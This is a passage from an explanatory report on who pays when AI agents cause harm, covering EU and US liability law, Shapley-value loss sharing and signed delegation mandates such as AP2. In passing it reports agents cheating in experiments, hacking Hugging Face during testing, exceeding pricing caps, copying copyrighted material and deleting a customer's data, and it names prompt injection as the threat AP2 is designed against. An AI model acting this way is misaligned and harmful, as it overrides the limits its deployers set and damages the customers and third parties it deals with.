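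Some members of the European Parliament want to revive the idea. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed one of them, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about the gaps that the withdrawal left. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new legislation in an October debate. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and said a new law should also cover testing and development. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap at those stages, because a manufacturer has a defence if it never put the product on the market or into service. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face.

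Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But the Act mainly lets regulators supervise and fine companies, so it does not resolve the complaint that victims have no easy route to compensation.

### When a customer becomes the provider under the AI Act

The EU AI Act places most duties for a high-risk system on its provider, the company that developed it or had it developed and offers it under its own name. Article 25 moves those duties to another company in three situations:

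1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
3. It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general-purpose chatbot, so that it becomes high-risk.

A European broker that used a general-purpose model to decide which applicants were creditworthy would fall into the third situation and have to take on the provider's duties of testing, documentation and risk management. If it used the model only to add a markup, it might have none of those duties.

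When the duties move, the original provider must still give the new one the information and technical access it needs, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can therefore reduce its obligations by forbidding such uses in its terms. A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is far more than writing instructions for an agent takes.

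These rules determine who answers to a regulator and do not directly entitle a victim to compensation. They can still affect a lawsuit because, under the European Union directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume a defect.

### When an agent picks another company's tool while running

Liability rules for components usually assume that a person or company chose the parts before the product went on sale. Srinivasan describes a case in which the first agent picks the next one while running. A US court would then have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a product whose parts the developer never selected.

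The EU directive can be read two ways. A manufacturer is liable for a component if it integrated the component or consented to someone else doing so. A victim could argue that the agent's choice was the manufacturer's own act because the manufacturer built the software that made the choice. The manufacturer could point to the preamble, which says that making a connection technically possible, or not forbidding it, does not amount to consent.

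Even if the manufacturer won that argument, the victim could claim that the agent itself was defective because it chose tools badly. Courts must consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can expect to use with the agent. This claim is probably the stronger one, because connecting to outside tools is often the purpose of an agent. The tool's supplier could also be liable for defects in the tool.

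The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its tools and components, covering the information and access the provider needs. Such an agreement is hard to arrange when the agent has only just found the supplier.

Srinivasan suggests that legislators could presume the developer of the agent that made the choice is primarily responsible, and let that developer prove otherwise. This would give victims an obvious first defendant, who can limit which tools the agent may use. But in many systems the deployer decides which tools are available, so evidence that the deployer did so should be enough to rebut the presumption.

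### The case for and against making developers pay

The main economic argument for making developers liable is that they can fix a fault once for everyone. Gabison and Xian connect this with the principle that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Users may be unable to detect a defect in a model, or to correct one they find.

Suppose 100 brokers set prices with a model that has a flaw that causes overcharging. If each broker must spend $10,000 to find the flaw and work around it, the total cost is $1 million. If the developer can fix the model for $200,000, it makes sense to give the developer a reason to do so. But if only ten brokers use the model to set prices, their precautions cost $100,000 in total, half as much as the developer's fix. Whether the developer should answer therefore depends partly on how many deployers face the same risk.

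A second argument is that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when the evidence is inside a developer's lab. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, makes this argument and adds that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that cannot test or fix the model. It wants strict liability for the most advanced AI, whose development it compares to blasting with explosives. The EU directive addresses the evidence problem less drastically, by requiring disclosure and presuming a defect if the supplier refuses.

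Developers reply that they cannot foresee how every customer will use a model. Deployers choose the goal, write the instructions and grant the permissions. Vaid's experiments partly support this reply. One sentence in the instructions led many agents to cheat, but some models cheated far more than others given the same task. Developers that pay for every harm may raise prices for all customers, so that careful deployers subsidise careless ones. Solicitors Journal reports a similar objection to strict liability in general, that it treats careful and careless companies alike and may discourage useful agents.

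Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users should divide the risk by contract, once courts and legislators have made clear who is liable by default. That can work between a developer and a broker, but it doesn't help a borrower who had no part in the negotiation.

The 6.29% rate has five possible causes, so a single rule is unlikely to suit every case. The table assumes that the law allowed borrowers to recover a financial loss from a supplier.

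| What happened | Best claim against a supplier | The supplier's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| The agent charged more to borrowers who haggled less | The developer could have made the model's pricing more consistent | The broker chose to let it bargain |
| It counted questions as work | Weak, unless the developer recommended the instruction | The broker wrote the instruction |
| It steered trusting borrowers to the dearer offer | Other models resist this kind of steering | The broker mentioned its commission |
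| It went above the broker's cap | The model disobeyed a clear limit | The broker could have enforced the cap with ordinary software |
| It used an unsuitable sub-agent | The sub-agent's supplier did not say which loans it was built for | It did say, and the broker's agent ignored the warning |

The case against the developer is strongest when the agent exceeds the cap, because the broker gave a sensible instruction and the model failed to follow it. A model that followed its instructions perfectly would still have charged for questions, so the case is weakest there.

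### Lawsuits or new rules in the United States

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration argued that the threat of lawsuits would keep AI safer than new regulation would. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But according to The Fulcrum, a federal policy framework from earlier that year recommended that Congress avoid open-ended liability and not hold developers responsible when others misuse their tools.

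Lawsuits work only if existing law makes somebody liable. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, describing conduct by agents that would be criminal if a human were responsible for it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was more optimistic about civil claims when he testified at a Senate hearing on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought state injury law and the federal ban on unfair practices could provide accountability, but also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. Several Republican senators stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Lawsuits also do little about losses as small as $162.

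The proposals before Congress differ in how careless a developer must be before it has to pay. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley described it as covering reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users, but it would not help with an overcharge.

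Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Other drafts might remove some laws that victims now use. In June, Trahan and a Republican, Jay Obernolte, proposed overriding certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a draft by Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies but also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law might displace California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming an AI's autonomy.

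### What the AI LEAD Act would change for the borrowers

The *AI LEAD Act*, an older bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, bears most directly on the loan chain. It would let people sue in federal court over defective AI systems. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", which would remove the main obstacle to a product claim by a group B borrower. A developer would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the victim had no contract with the developer. The bill also treats a system's unexpected behaviours as part of its design. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn put similar provisions into a broader draft, according to her office.

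The borrower would still have to prove a defect, and a court might find that charging her an extra $2.70 a month does not make an agent "unreasonably dangerous." She could instead try to show that the developer designed the model carelessly or failed to give adequate warnings.

The bill is much more lenient toward deployers. A broker would be liable in the developer's place only if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Using the system as the developer intended would count as neither. If the developer was in court and able to pay, the judge would have to dismiss from the case a broker that had done nothing else covered by the bill. A broker that wrote a careless instruction within the intended use might therefore avoid liability under the federal bill, although borrowers could still sue it under state law.

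If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the broker might have to pay for the developer's defect and then try to recover the money. The bill has no equivalent rule for a bankrupt broker. If the broker's own instruction caused the overcharge and the broker could not pay, the borrowers would have no claim against the developer under the bill.

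## Dividing the loss among several responsible parties

A law can make several companies liable for the same harm without settling how much each one pays. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects the Trump administration's reliance on liability to cause conflicts over who pays.

Suppose investigators find that three faults in the loan chain combined to cause the loss. The broker told its AI agent to charge for the work each application took, which added $27,000 to what group B paid. A flaw in the developer's model made the agent's rates drift above what its instructions allowed, which added the other $54,000. The lender had skipped a check of the broker's agent that would have exposed both problems before the first loan. A court holds all three companies liable and sets their shares at $40,500 for the lender, $13,500 for the broker and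 $27,000 for the developer. The court could have reached those figures with the Shapley value, a method explained below.

### Who bears the risk that one company cannot pay

Under joint and several liability, the borrowers may collect the whole $81,000 from any one of the three companies. As Friedenberg and Halpern explain in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019), the company that pays must then try to recover the other two companies' shares. Lawyers call this a claim for contribution. If the lender paid everything, it could claim $13,500 from the broker and $27,000 from the developer.

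The alternative is several liability, under which each company owes the borrowers only its own share. The borrowers have to collect from all three companies, but the companies don't need to claim contribution from each other.

The two rules lead to the same payments as long as everyone can pay. They differ if, say, the broker is insolvent.

| Situation | Lender pays | Broker pays | Developer pays | Borrowers go without |
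|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | $40,500 | $13,500 | $27,000 | $0 |
| Broker insolvent, joint and several liability, its share spread in proportion | $48,600 | $0 | $32,400 | $0 |
| Broker insolvent, joint and several liability, its share left with the lender that paid | $54,000 | $0 | $27,000 | $0 |
| Broker insolvent, liability by share only | $40,500 | $0 | $27,000 | $13,500 |

When the court spreads the broker's share in the ratio of the other two shares, 60 to 40, the lender takes on $8,100 of the missing $13,500 and the developer $5,400. If each party is liable only for its own share, each of the 500 borrowers loses $27. A company that has money but is beyond the court's reach creates the same problem.

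The main argument for joint and several liability is that the borrowers did nothing wrong, so the companies at fault should bear the risk that one of them can't pay. The lender also chose to work with the broker and could have looked into its finances. This argument is weaker against a developer that sells access to thousands of brokers and never meets them. If the lender and the broker both went bankrupt, the developer would owe $81,000, three times its share.

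US states use different rules, and some combine them. California keeps joint and several liability for financial losses. In Texas, a defendant in an ordinary injury or negligence case generally owes the whole loss only if its share of the responsibility is more than 50%. The lender's share is exactly 50%, so it would owe $40,500 there, but a slightly larger share could make it liable for the whole loss.

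A company that pays more than its share may also have no claim for contribution. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that an airline liable for underpaying women could not seek contribution from the unions that had negotiated the wages, because the federal statutes gave it no such right. The federal credit statute does not mention contribution either, so a lender that paid borrowers under it might have to rely on its contract with the broker to recover any of the money.

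Settlements also shift the risk. Suppose the developer settles with the borrowers for $10,000. Some courts subtract that payment from the $81,000 total, so the other two companies owe $71,000. Others subtract the developer's full $27,000 share, so the other two companies owe $54,000 and the borrowers lose the $17,000 difference.

Making each party liable only for its share would be particularly hard on victims if a court assigned a share to the AI agent. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that responsibility could extend to AI agents where tracing it to a person becomes impractical. If a court assigned 20% to the broker's agent, which has no assets, the borrowers would be unable to recover $16,200. A court can avoid this by dividing the loss only among people and companies.

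### Fault, cause and the cost of prevention

One way to divide the loss is by degree of fault, meaning how far each company fell short of reasonable care. Colorado has adopted this approach in a law on automated decisions that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers fields including financial and lending services. If an automated decision breaks the state's anti-discrimination law, the developer and the deployer are liable based on their relative fault, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. The developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to.

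Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already exists. A Colorado court would still have to decide what percentage of the fault each party bears. It might also have to look outside this law for a rule about the lender, which did not develop the system and may not have deployed it.

A second basis is causal contribution, or how much of the loss each company's conduct produced, and it can divide the loss very differently. Suppose the broker had ignored borrowers' complaints about paying for their questions, while the flaw in the model was hard to find. A jury might put 50% of the fault on the broker, 30% on the lender and 20% on the developer, even though the broker's instruction produced only a third of the overcharge.

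Causal contribution is also hard to measure. If the lender had run its check, it would have prevented the whole $81,000 loss. Without the developer's flaw, the loss would have been $54,000 smaller, and without the broker's instruction, $27,000 smaller. Those amounts add up to $162,000, twice the actual loss, because each dollar of loss required both the lender's omission and one of the other two faults.

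The third basis is who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, a test Gabison and Xian apply to AI suppliers. Suppose the broker could have rewritten its instruction for $500, and the lender's check would have cost $10,000. The developer's $200,000 fix, again spread across 100 brokers, comes to $2,000 per broker. It is cheapest for the broker and the developer to correct their own mistakes, at a combined cost of $2,500, so the lender pays nothing on this basis.

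But if only ten brokers use the model, the developer's fix costs $20,000 per broker. The lender's check is then the cheapest way to prevent the whole loss, so the lender should bear all of it. Its share rises from zero to 100 percent because fewer brokers use the model, and the lender may not know how many do.

US courts usually consider both the nature of each party's conduct and the strength of its causal connection to the harm. The American Law Institute's restatement on dividing liability lists both factors but leaves the weighing to the judge or jury, so two juries could hear the same evidence and settle on different percentages.

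### Working out shares with the Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing the gains from cooperation, and others have since used it to divide costs and blame. A party's Shapley value is the average amount its conduct adds to the loss across every order in which the parties' conduct could be added.

The calculation uses the loss that each combination of faults would have caused. Group B would have overpaid $27,000 if only the lender and broker had been at fault, and $54,000 if only the lender and developer had been. With all three at fault, it overpaid $81,000. Any other combination would have caused no loss.

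Calculating the shares means starting with no faults and no loss, adding the faults one at a time, and recording how much the loss grows at each step. Three faults can be added in six orders.

| Order in which the faults are added | Lender adds | Broker adds | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender, broker, developer | $0 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| Lender, developer, broker | $0 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
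| Broker, lender, developer | $27,000 | $0 | $54,000 |
| Broker, developer, lender | $81,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer, lender, broker | $54,000 | $27,000 | $0 |
| Developer, broker, lender | $81,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$40,500** | **$13,500** | **$27,000** |

In the third row, for example, the broker's careless instruction adds no loss at first because the lender's check would have caught it. Adding the lender's omission lets the $27,000 overcharge through, and adding the developer's flaw adds the remaining $54,000.

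The calculation is simpler in this case because every dollar of the loss depended on the lender's fault and one other party's, and the method splits each dollar equally between the two. The lender and broker therefore each bear $13,500 of the first $27,000, and the lender and developer each bear $27,000 of the remaining $54,000.

The method has a strong mathematical justification. Friedenberg and Halpern rely on H. Peyton Young's 1985 proof that only the Shapley value meets three conditions: the shares must add up to the whole, they must not depend on the parties' names, and if a party contributes at least as much to every group in one case as in another, its share in the first case must not be smaller. In 2016, Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez also found that the method fitted some past judgments and legal writing when they applied it to injury cases in which the damage from each act depended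 on earlier acts.

On the loan chain's numbers, the choice of basis matters a great deal.

| Basis | Lender | Broker | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of fault, on the invented jury's percentages | $24,300 | $40,500 | $16,200 |
| Causal contribution, by the Shapley value | $40,500 | $13,500 | $27,000 |
| Cheapest prevention, if 100 brokers use the model | $0 | $27,000 | $54,000 |
| Cheapest prevention, if ten brokers use the model | $81,000 | $0 | $0 |

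### Why the Shapley value cannot settle the dispute alone

Only one of the losses in the calculation happened. The others are estimates of what would have happened if a company had acted differently, and each side's experts will estimate them differently. If the developer's expert persuaded the court that the lender's and broker's faults alone would have caused a loss of $40,500 instead of $27,000, the developer's share would fall from $27,000 to $22,500. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of parties, from eight combinations of faults for three parties to 1,024 for ten.

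These estimates are easier to make when investigators can rerun the events. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the risk in a simulation among the individual actions of AI agents. It replays the simulation, keeping some actions and replacing the rest with ones that experts have marked as safe. The broker could try something similar by giving its agent a corrected instruction and rerunning the conversations. But a real borrower who received a different quote might have replied differently or gone to another lender. The result also depends on what the experts consider safe, which is partly a judgement about how the agent should have behaved.

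The Shapley value also measures cause, not blame. The broker's share is $13,500 whether it overlooked the problem or ignored 50 complaints. A court therefore has to decide who was at fault before it can use the method. If it found that the developer had taken every reasonable precaution and was not liable, the flaw in the model would count as part of the background, like bad weather. On the same figures, the developer's whole share would move to the lender, raising the lender's share to $67,500, and the broker's would stay at $13,500.

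Each party's share also depends on how many parties were at fault, which is awkward for long delegation chains. Suppose an outside auditor also had to check the broker's agent, and the auditor and the lender could each have prevented the whole loss. Each dollar of the loss would then have required three faults, so the lender and the auditor would pay $27,000 each, the developer $18,000 and the broker $9,000. The developer would pay $9,000 less because the auditor had also been careless.

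### Fixed shares of the actual loss

One way to avoid estimating hypothetical losses is to make each party pay a fixed percentage of the actual loss. Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues (2026) study this approach for supply chains in *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation*. In their model, a company hit by a shock has to cancel one of its contracts. The company on the other side must then cancel one of its own, and so on down the chain. The goal is to make each company choose the cancellation that leads to the smallest total loss.

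A rule that charges each company only for the loss it directly causes can lead a company to cause a much larger total loss. Suppose a company must cancel one of two orders. Cancelling the first costs its customer $110 and affects nobody else. Cancelling the second costs another customer $100 but leads to further cancellations, bringing the total loss to $1,000. If the company pays only for the direct loss, it will cancel the second order to save $10. If it pays 30% of the total loss, it will cancel the first, because $33 is less than $300.

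Gudmundsson and colleagues prove that fixed-percentage rules are the only ones that meet four conditions: they minimize the total loss, depend only on losses that actually happen, give no pair of companies a reason to collude, and work the same way at any scale. They suggest basing each company's percentage on how many of the possible routes through the network include it. Those percentages are the Shapley value of a related route-counting problem.

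This method yields shares without evidence about what would have happened otherwise. But it ignores fault, and a company may have to pay for a failure on a route it had no part in. Companies might accept that in a contract, but a court would find it hard to impose afterwards. The model also assumes that making the better choice costs the company nothing. If the $110 cancellation also cost the company $300 in extra work, the company would no longer choose it, because its liability would fall by only $267, even though the loss to others would fall by $890.

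### Measuring blame with beliefs and costs

Computer scientists have also tried to define blame mathematically. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, base it on what a person believed before acting. In simplified form, for one alternative the person could have chosen:

degree of blame = d × (N − c) ÷ N

Here, d is how much more likely the person thought the harm was under her action than under the alternative, and c is the extra cost of that alternative. N is a number larger than any of the costs and determines how far cost counts as an excuse. The person's overall degree of blame is the highest value the formula gives for any available alternative.

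Suppose the broker believed that skipping a $10,000 test would raise the chance of an overcharge from 10% to 30%, so d is 0.2. If N is $50,000, the broker's degree of blame is 0.16. If N is $20,000, the cost is a better excuse, and the degree of blame falls to 0.10. Whoever applies the formula has to choose N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow blame to be based on the beliefs a person should have had, so a drunk driver cannot escape blame by believing he was driving safely.

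This definition gives each party a degree of blame between 0 and 1, but the degrees need not add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares of a loss. It also works poorly for groups. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of the men overfish. Each man expects at least ten others to overfish, so he believes his own choice makes almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out, yet the definition gives each man almost no blame. Vaid's experiments with cheating AI agents raised the same difficulty, because removing one bad example would often have changed nothing.

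Friedenberg and Halpern first ask how much the group could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and how difficult that would have been. They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value. The fishermen share a lot of blame if they could easily have agreed on a limit, but very little if no two of them spoke the same language.

In another of their examples, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone agrees is good, but five members vote no. Calculated from the beliefs and costs of one member who voted no, the group's blame is about 0.390 and hers is about 0.073, or 19% of the total. If changing her vote had cost her a quarter as much, her blame would be 0.120. A member who voted yes still gets 0.022 of blame, since she could have put more pressure on the others.

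This method yields shares only after someone has supplied the beliefs, the costs and N. The committee figures come from each member's own point of view, so they can't simply be added together. A court would have to choose one set of beliefs and costs for every company, and the parties would argue about those instead of the percentages. Some philosophers doubt that group blame can always be divided. In 1968, David Cooper compared group blame to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be credited to individual ingredients.

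### Methods that list considerations

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a diagram called the Operational Agency Graph to help courts trace responsibility through AI systems. It has a point for each person, company and AI agent, with arrows for their influence on one another. A court labels each arrow Heavy, Moderate or Light based on the goal a system pursued, the harm the system could have predicted, and the safeguards its makers built in.

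In their main example, a user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer's arrow would be Heavy if it had rewarded CreatorBot for collecting data quickly, known from its own tests that this led to illegal copying, and relied on a blocklist that was easy to get around. The user's arrow would be Light if her request had been innocent, but Heavy if she had told the agent to get past a competitor's access restrictions.

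The graph helps organise evidence and keeps the inquiry from stopping at an AI agent that can't pay, but it doesn't determine each party's share of the loss. If the developer and the user both have Heavy arrows, a court still doesn't know whether to divide the loss equally. Mukherjee and Chang say a court could use a scale of 1 to 5 instead, but a company rated 4 is not necessarily twice as responsible as one rated 2.

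Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, discuss who should decide whether a person's AI agent may use her account on a platform, such as an online shop. They propose requiring platforms to admit certified agents. Their economic model uses the Shapley value to divide the gains among the user, the agent's provider and the platform. They do not use it to divide losses, and they say the model does not produce a unique liability rule.

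Instead, they assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control each risk:

- The agent's provider answers for actions outside the user's permission, unsafe automation and missing logs.
- The platform answers for shutting out certified agents without good reason and for negligent security.
- The account holder answers for fraudulent instructions, for using an agent unlawfully and for knowingly overriding warnings.
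- The certifier answers for corrupt or grossly negligent reviews.

This list leaves gaps when applied to the PocketOS deletion. Cursor, which supplied the agent, might be responsible for unsafe automation, and Railway for weak security on its interface, but the list gives no way to divide the loss between them. PocketOS, the account holder, was careless with its access token, but the list makes account holders responsible only for deliberate or knowing misconduct. It also omits the developer of the underlying model. Zhang and Xu designed the list for certified agents, so these gaps matter less if certification would have caught such problems.

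Burgess puts responsibility further down the chain. Under his Downstream Principle, whoever accepts and acts on another party's output is responsible for that choice. For example, the company running an AI agent is responsible for following the model's suggestions because it doesn't have to follow them. In the loan chain, the broker would be responsible for using the model's prices and the lender for buying the loans. Taken literally, the principle means the borrower would also be responsible for accepting a quote of 6.29%, although she could not see the markup. Burgess still holds suppliers responsible for serious bugs and accepts that negligence can change how responsibility is divided, but he gives no method for calculating shares.

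### When two strategies do more harm together

Some losses are hard to divide even with perfect information. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated an online marketplace with six sellers, one platform and an AI agent that shopped for consumers. The platform ranked the products and could favour sellers that paid more. Sellers could bid for a better position and write descriptions designed to influence the agent. The agent was a formula with built-in biases, such as a preference for products near the top of the list.

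The platform and the sellers did not communicate, and each learned by trial and error which choices earned it the most. Affonso ran each market for 20,000 rounds, repeated it 100 times, and measured the quality of what consumers got minus the price.

| Who learned to exploit the agent | Average benefit to consumers | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% better |
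| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% worse |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% worse |

If the two strategies had worked independently, the combined harm would have been 27.0 minus 9.6, or 17.4%. The actual harm was more than twice that. Sellers acting alone helped consumers because the platform still ranked products by quality, and the better sellers had more money to spend on their descriptions. Once the platform ranked by payment, sellers of poor products could buy the positions that the agent favoured.

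The size of the effect depends on the biases that Affonso gave the agent. He based them on tests of earlier models, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Newer models may be harder to exploit.

The 37.1 points of harm can be divided in several ways, and the results give no reason to prefer any one of them. Assigning each side the harm it did alone accounts for only 17.4 points and leaves 19.7 unassigned. Assigning each side the harm that would disappear without it gives 46.7 points to the platform and 10.1 to the sellers, which together exceed the total. The Shapley value gives 36.85 points to the platform and 0.25 to the sellers, because it splits the extra 19.7 points equally. The equal split follows from the method's mathematical conditions, and nothing in the simulation shows that either side produced half of the extra harm.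 The same is true of the loan chain, where every dollar of loss required two faults.

A court could avoid dividing the loss by making the platform pay for all of it, because the platform controlled the ranking and could have prevented the harm. Affonso also sees the platform as the natural place to intervene. But when he removed the agent's biases, the extra harm fell from 19.7 points to 0.7, so the company that built the shopping agent could also have prevented most of it. Consumers would also need a legal basis for their claim. Competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement, and the two sides in the simulation had not made one.

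## Settling responsibility in advance through contracts, limits and insurance

Companies can avoid much of the argument over how to divide responsibility by agreeing beforehand what an AI agent may do and who pays if it causes harm. A deployer first has to decide how much discretion to give the agent, because every later safeguard has to cover the harm that discretion allows.

### How much the agent decides and what its operator earns

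Suppose the lender and the broker could set up the loan chain again, with 500 borrowers in each group. They could lower the cap on markups, or charge everyone the same markup and pay the broker a flat fee, or let the agent keep bargaining while the broker tests the agent's prices once a year. Nobody appears to have compared these arrangements for AI agents, so the table uses the invented figures.

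| Arrangement | What group B overpays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1.2 points | About $56,000 instead of $81,000 | Prices can still differ below the cap |
| Same markup for all, with a flat fee | Nothing | Some borrowers lose a lower price |
| Bargaining with a yearly test | About $27,000 before the results arrive, which the broker would then have to repay | The test costs $10,000 and needs many loans |

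The flat fee closes the gap without making loans cheaper overall. The broker's 75% share of the markup on all 1,000 loans is about $476,000, so a fee of $476 per loan would leave its income unchanged. If the lender spread the same total markup equally across all borrowers, each group B borrower would pay about $81 less and each group A borrower about $81 more.

A flat fee suits a small broker best, because the broker makes too few loans for a yearly test to reveal much. A cap on each deal combined with regular checks makes more sense for the agents that negotiate Walmart's minor supply contracts, because their whole purpose is to bargain.

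A deployer can also gradually give an agent more discretion. Tomašev and colleagues suggest strict limits on transaction value and compulsory oversight for agents with little track record, and fewer restrictions for those that have earned trust. They warn that an agent can build a good record by accepting only easy tasks. A record is also less informative once the developer replaces the underlying model.

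With a flat fee, the broker no longer gains from a higher rate, but it still gains from closing more loans and from sending borrowers to whichever lender pays the largest fee. Nissan's lender lost business when it alone gave up markups. The broker's lender could also hold back 20% of each fee until the yearly test is complete. Over 1,000 loans, that comes to about $95,000, enough to repay group B if the test finds the full gap.

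### Giving the agent authority that others can check

A counterparty needs better evidence of an agent's authority than the agent's own claim. A delegation credential is a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do, for whom and until when. The signer signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses credentials called mandates. According to its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, AP2 is designed on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an agent. It therefore treats every AI agent as a potential attacker and relies on ordinary software to enforce limits. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that writes standards for secure sign-in, is developing payment standards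 for AI agents based on AP2 and a Mastercard system.

The documentation includes an example in which an agent buys a pair of trainers while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts the limits. It may buy one pair of a particular shoe from one named shop, for no more than $200, within an hour.
2. The user reads and approves these limits on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The software behind that screen creates signed "open" mandates, one for the order and one for the payment. Both contain the agent's public key, so a thief without the agent's secret key cannot use them.
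4. The agent finds the trainers for $199. The shop signs the exact order, and the agent signs "closed" mandates that tie the user's permission to that order.
5. The shop checks the order against the user's limits, and the payment companies check the payment. They must refuse if the purchase breaks a limit or if they do not recognise one. Either way, they return signed receipts.

The standard fields of a payment mandate do not include the user's name, so the signature links the mandate to the user. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two ways to do this. The user can sign with a digital credential issued to her by a bank or another outside body, or the company that provides the agent can sign after obtaining her consent. The second method is simpler, but everyone else has to trust the company's word that she agreed, and in a dispute the company may have its own interests to protect.

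When an agent hands over part of its task, it should also hand over only part of its authority. Tomašev and colleagues propose credentials to which each holder can add restrictions but from which it cannot remove any. In the loan chain, the permissions might narrow like this:

| Who receives the authority | What it may do | Highest markup | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, from the lender | Quote and arrange car loans | 1 point | End of the year |
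| Broker's AI agent, from the broker | Quote rates | 1 point | End of the month |
| Pricing sub-agent, from the AI agent | Suggest rates for 60-month loans | 0.8 points | In one hour |

Before buying a loan, the lender's software would check every signature back to the lender's own and refuse any rate outside the limits. If the broker withdrew its agent's authority, the sub-agent's authority would end too.

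However, narrowing each permission does not limit total spending. If an agent with $200 to spend gives two sub-agents $200 each, both can stay within their limits and together spend $400. Someone has to keep a running total, as AP2 requires when a mandate sets a budget for repeated purchases. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* does not cover hand-offs between shopping agents. *PAP* (2026), a draft internet protocol, would partly fill this gap by checking the scope and lifetime of the authority at every level of a chain.

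### What the signed records prove

Suppose the user later says she never agreed to spend more than $150. The mandates and receipts would show that she, or the agent's provider on her behalf, approved up to $200. They would also show what the shop offered, what the payment companies accepted, and whether the agent paid the wrong shop or spent too much.

They would not show that the trainers arrived, that $199 was a good price or that the user understood what she approved. Tomašev and colleagues point out that AP2 cannot check the quality of the work, hold money until delivery or reverse a payment. *VCAP-AP2* (Stone, 2026) proposes adding delivery checks, instructions for holding the money and a procedure for passing on disputes.

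The records do not determine who pays either. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks set their own liability rules. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether someone validly granted it legal authority.

A valid mandate can weaken the principal's case. If the agent makes a foolish purchase within its limits, the shop can use the signed permission to show that it was entitled to rely on the agent. Similarly, if the lender had allowed markups of up to 1.5 points, every 6.29% loan would pass its checks. Companies can add new kinds of limit to AP2, perhaps including one on markups, but checking each loan against a limit can't reveal a difference between groups.

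Payment limits also do not stop an agent from making promises. Sebastian Heyneman's agent committed him to the Davos sponsorship before any money moved. A mandate would have helped him only if the businessman dealing with the agent had asked to see it. If asking became routine, though, a counterparty who did not ask would find it harder to argue that he reasonably believed the agent had authority.

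### Liability firebreaks

In an ordinary delegation chain, liability passes back through the contracts. If Company X hires Company Y, which hires Company Z, and Z makes a mistake, X claims from Y and Y claims from Z. This becomes less reliable as the chain grows, because one missing or insolvent company can leave another with the loss. The user at the start of the chain can hardly investigate companies several links away.

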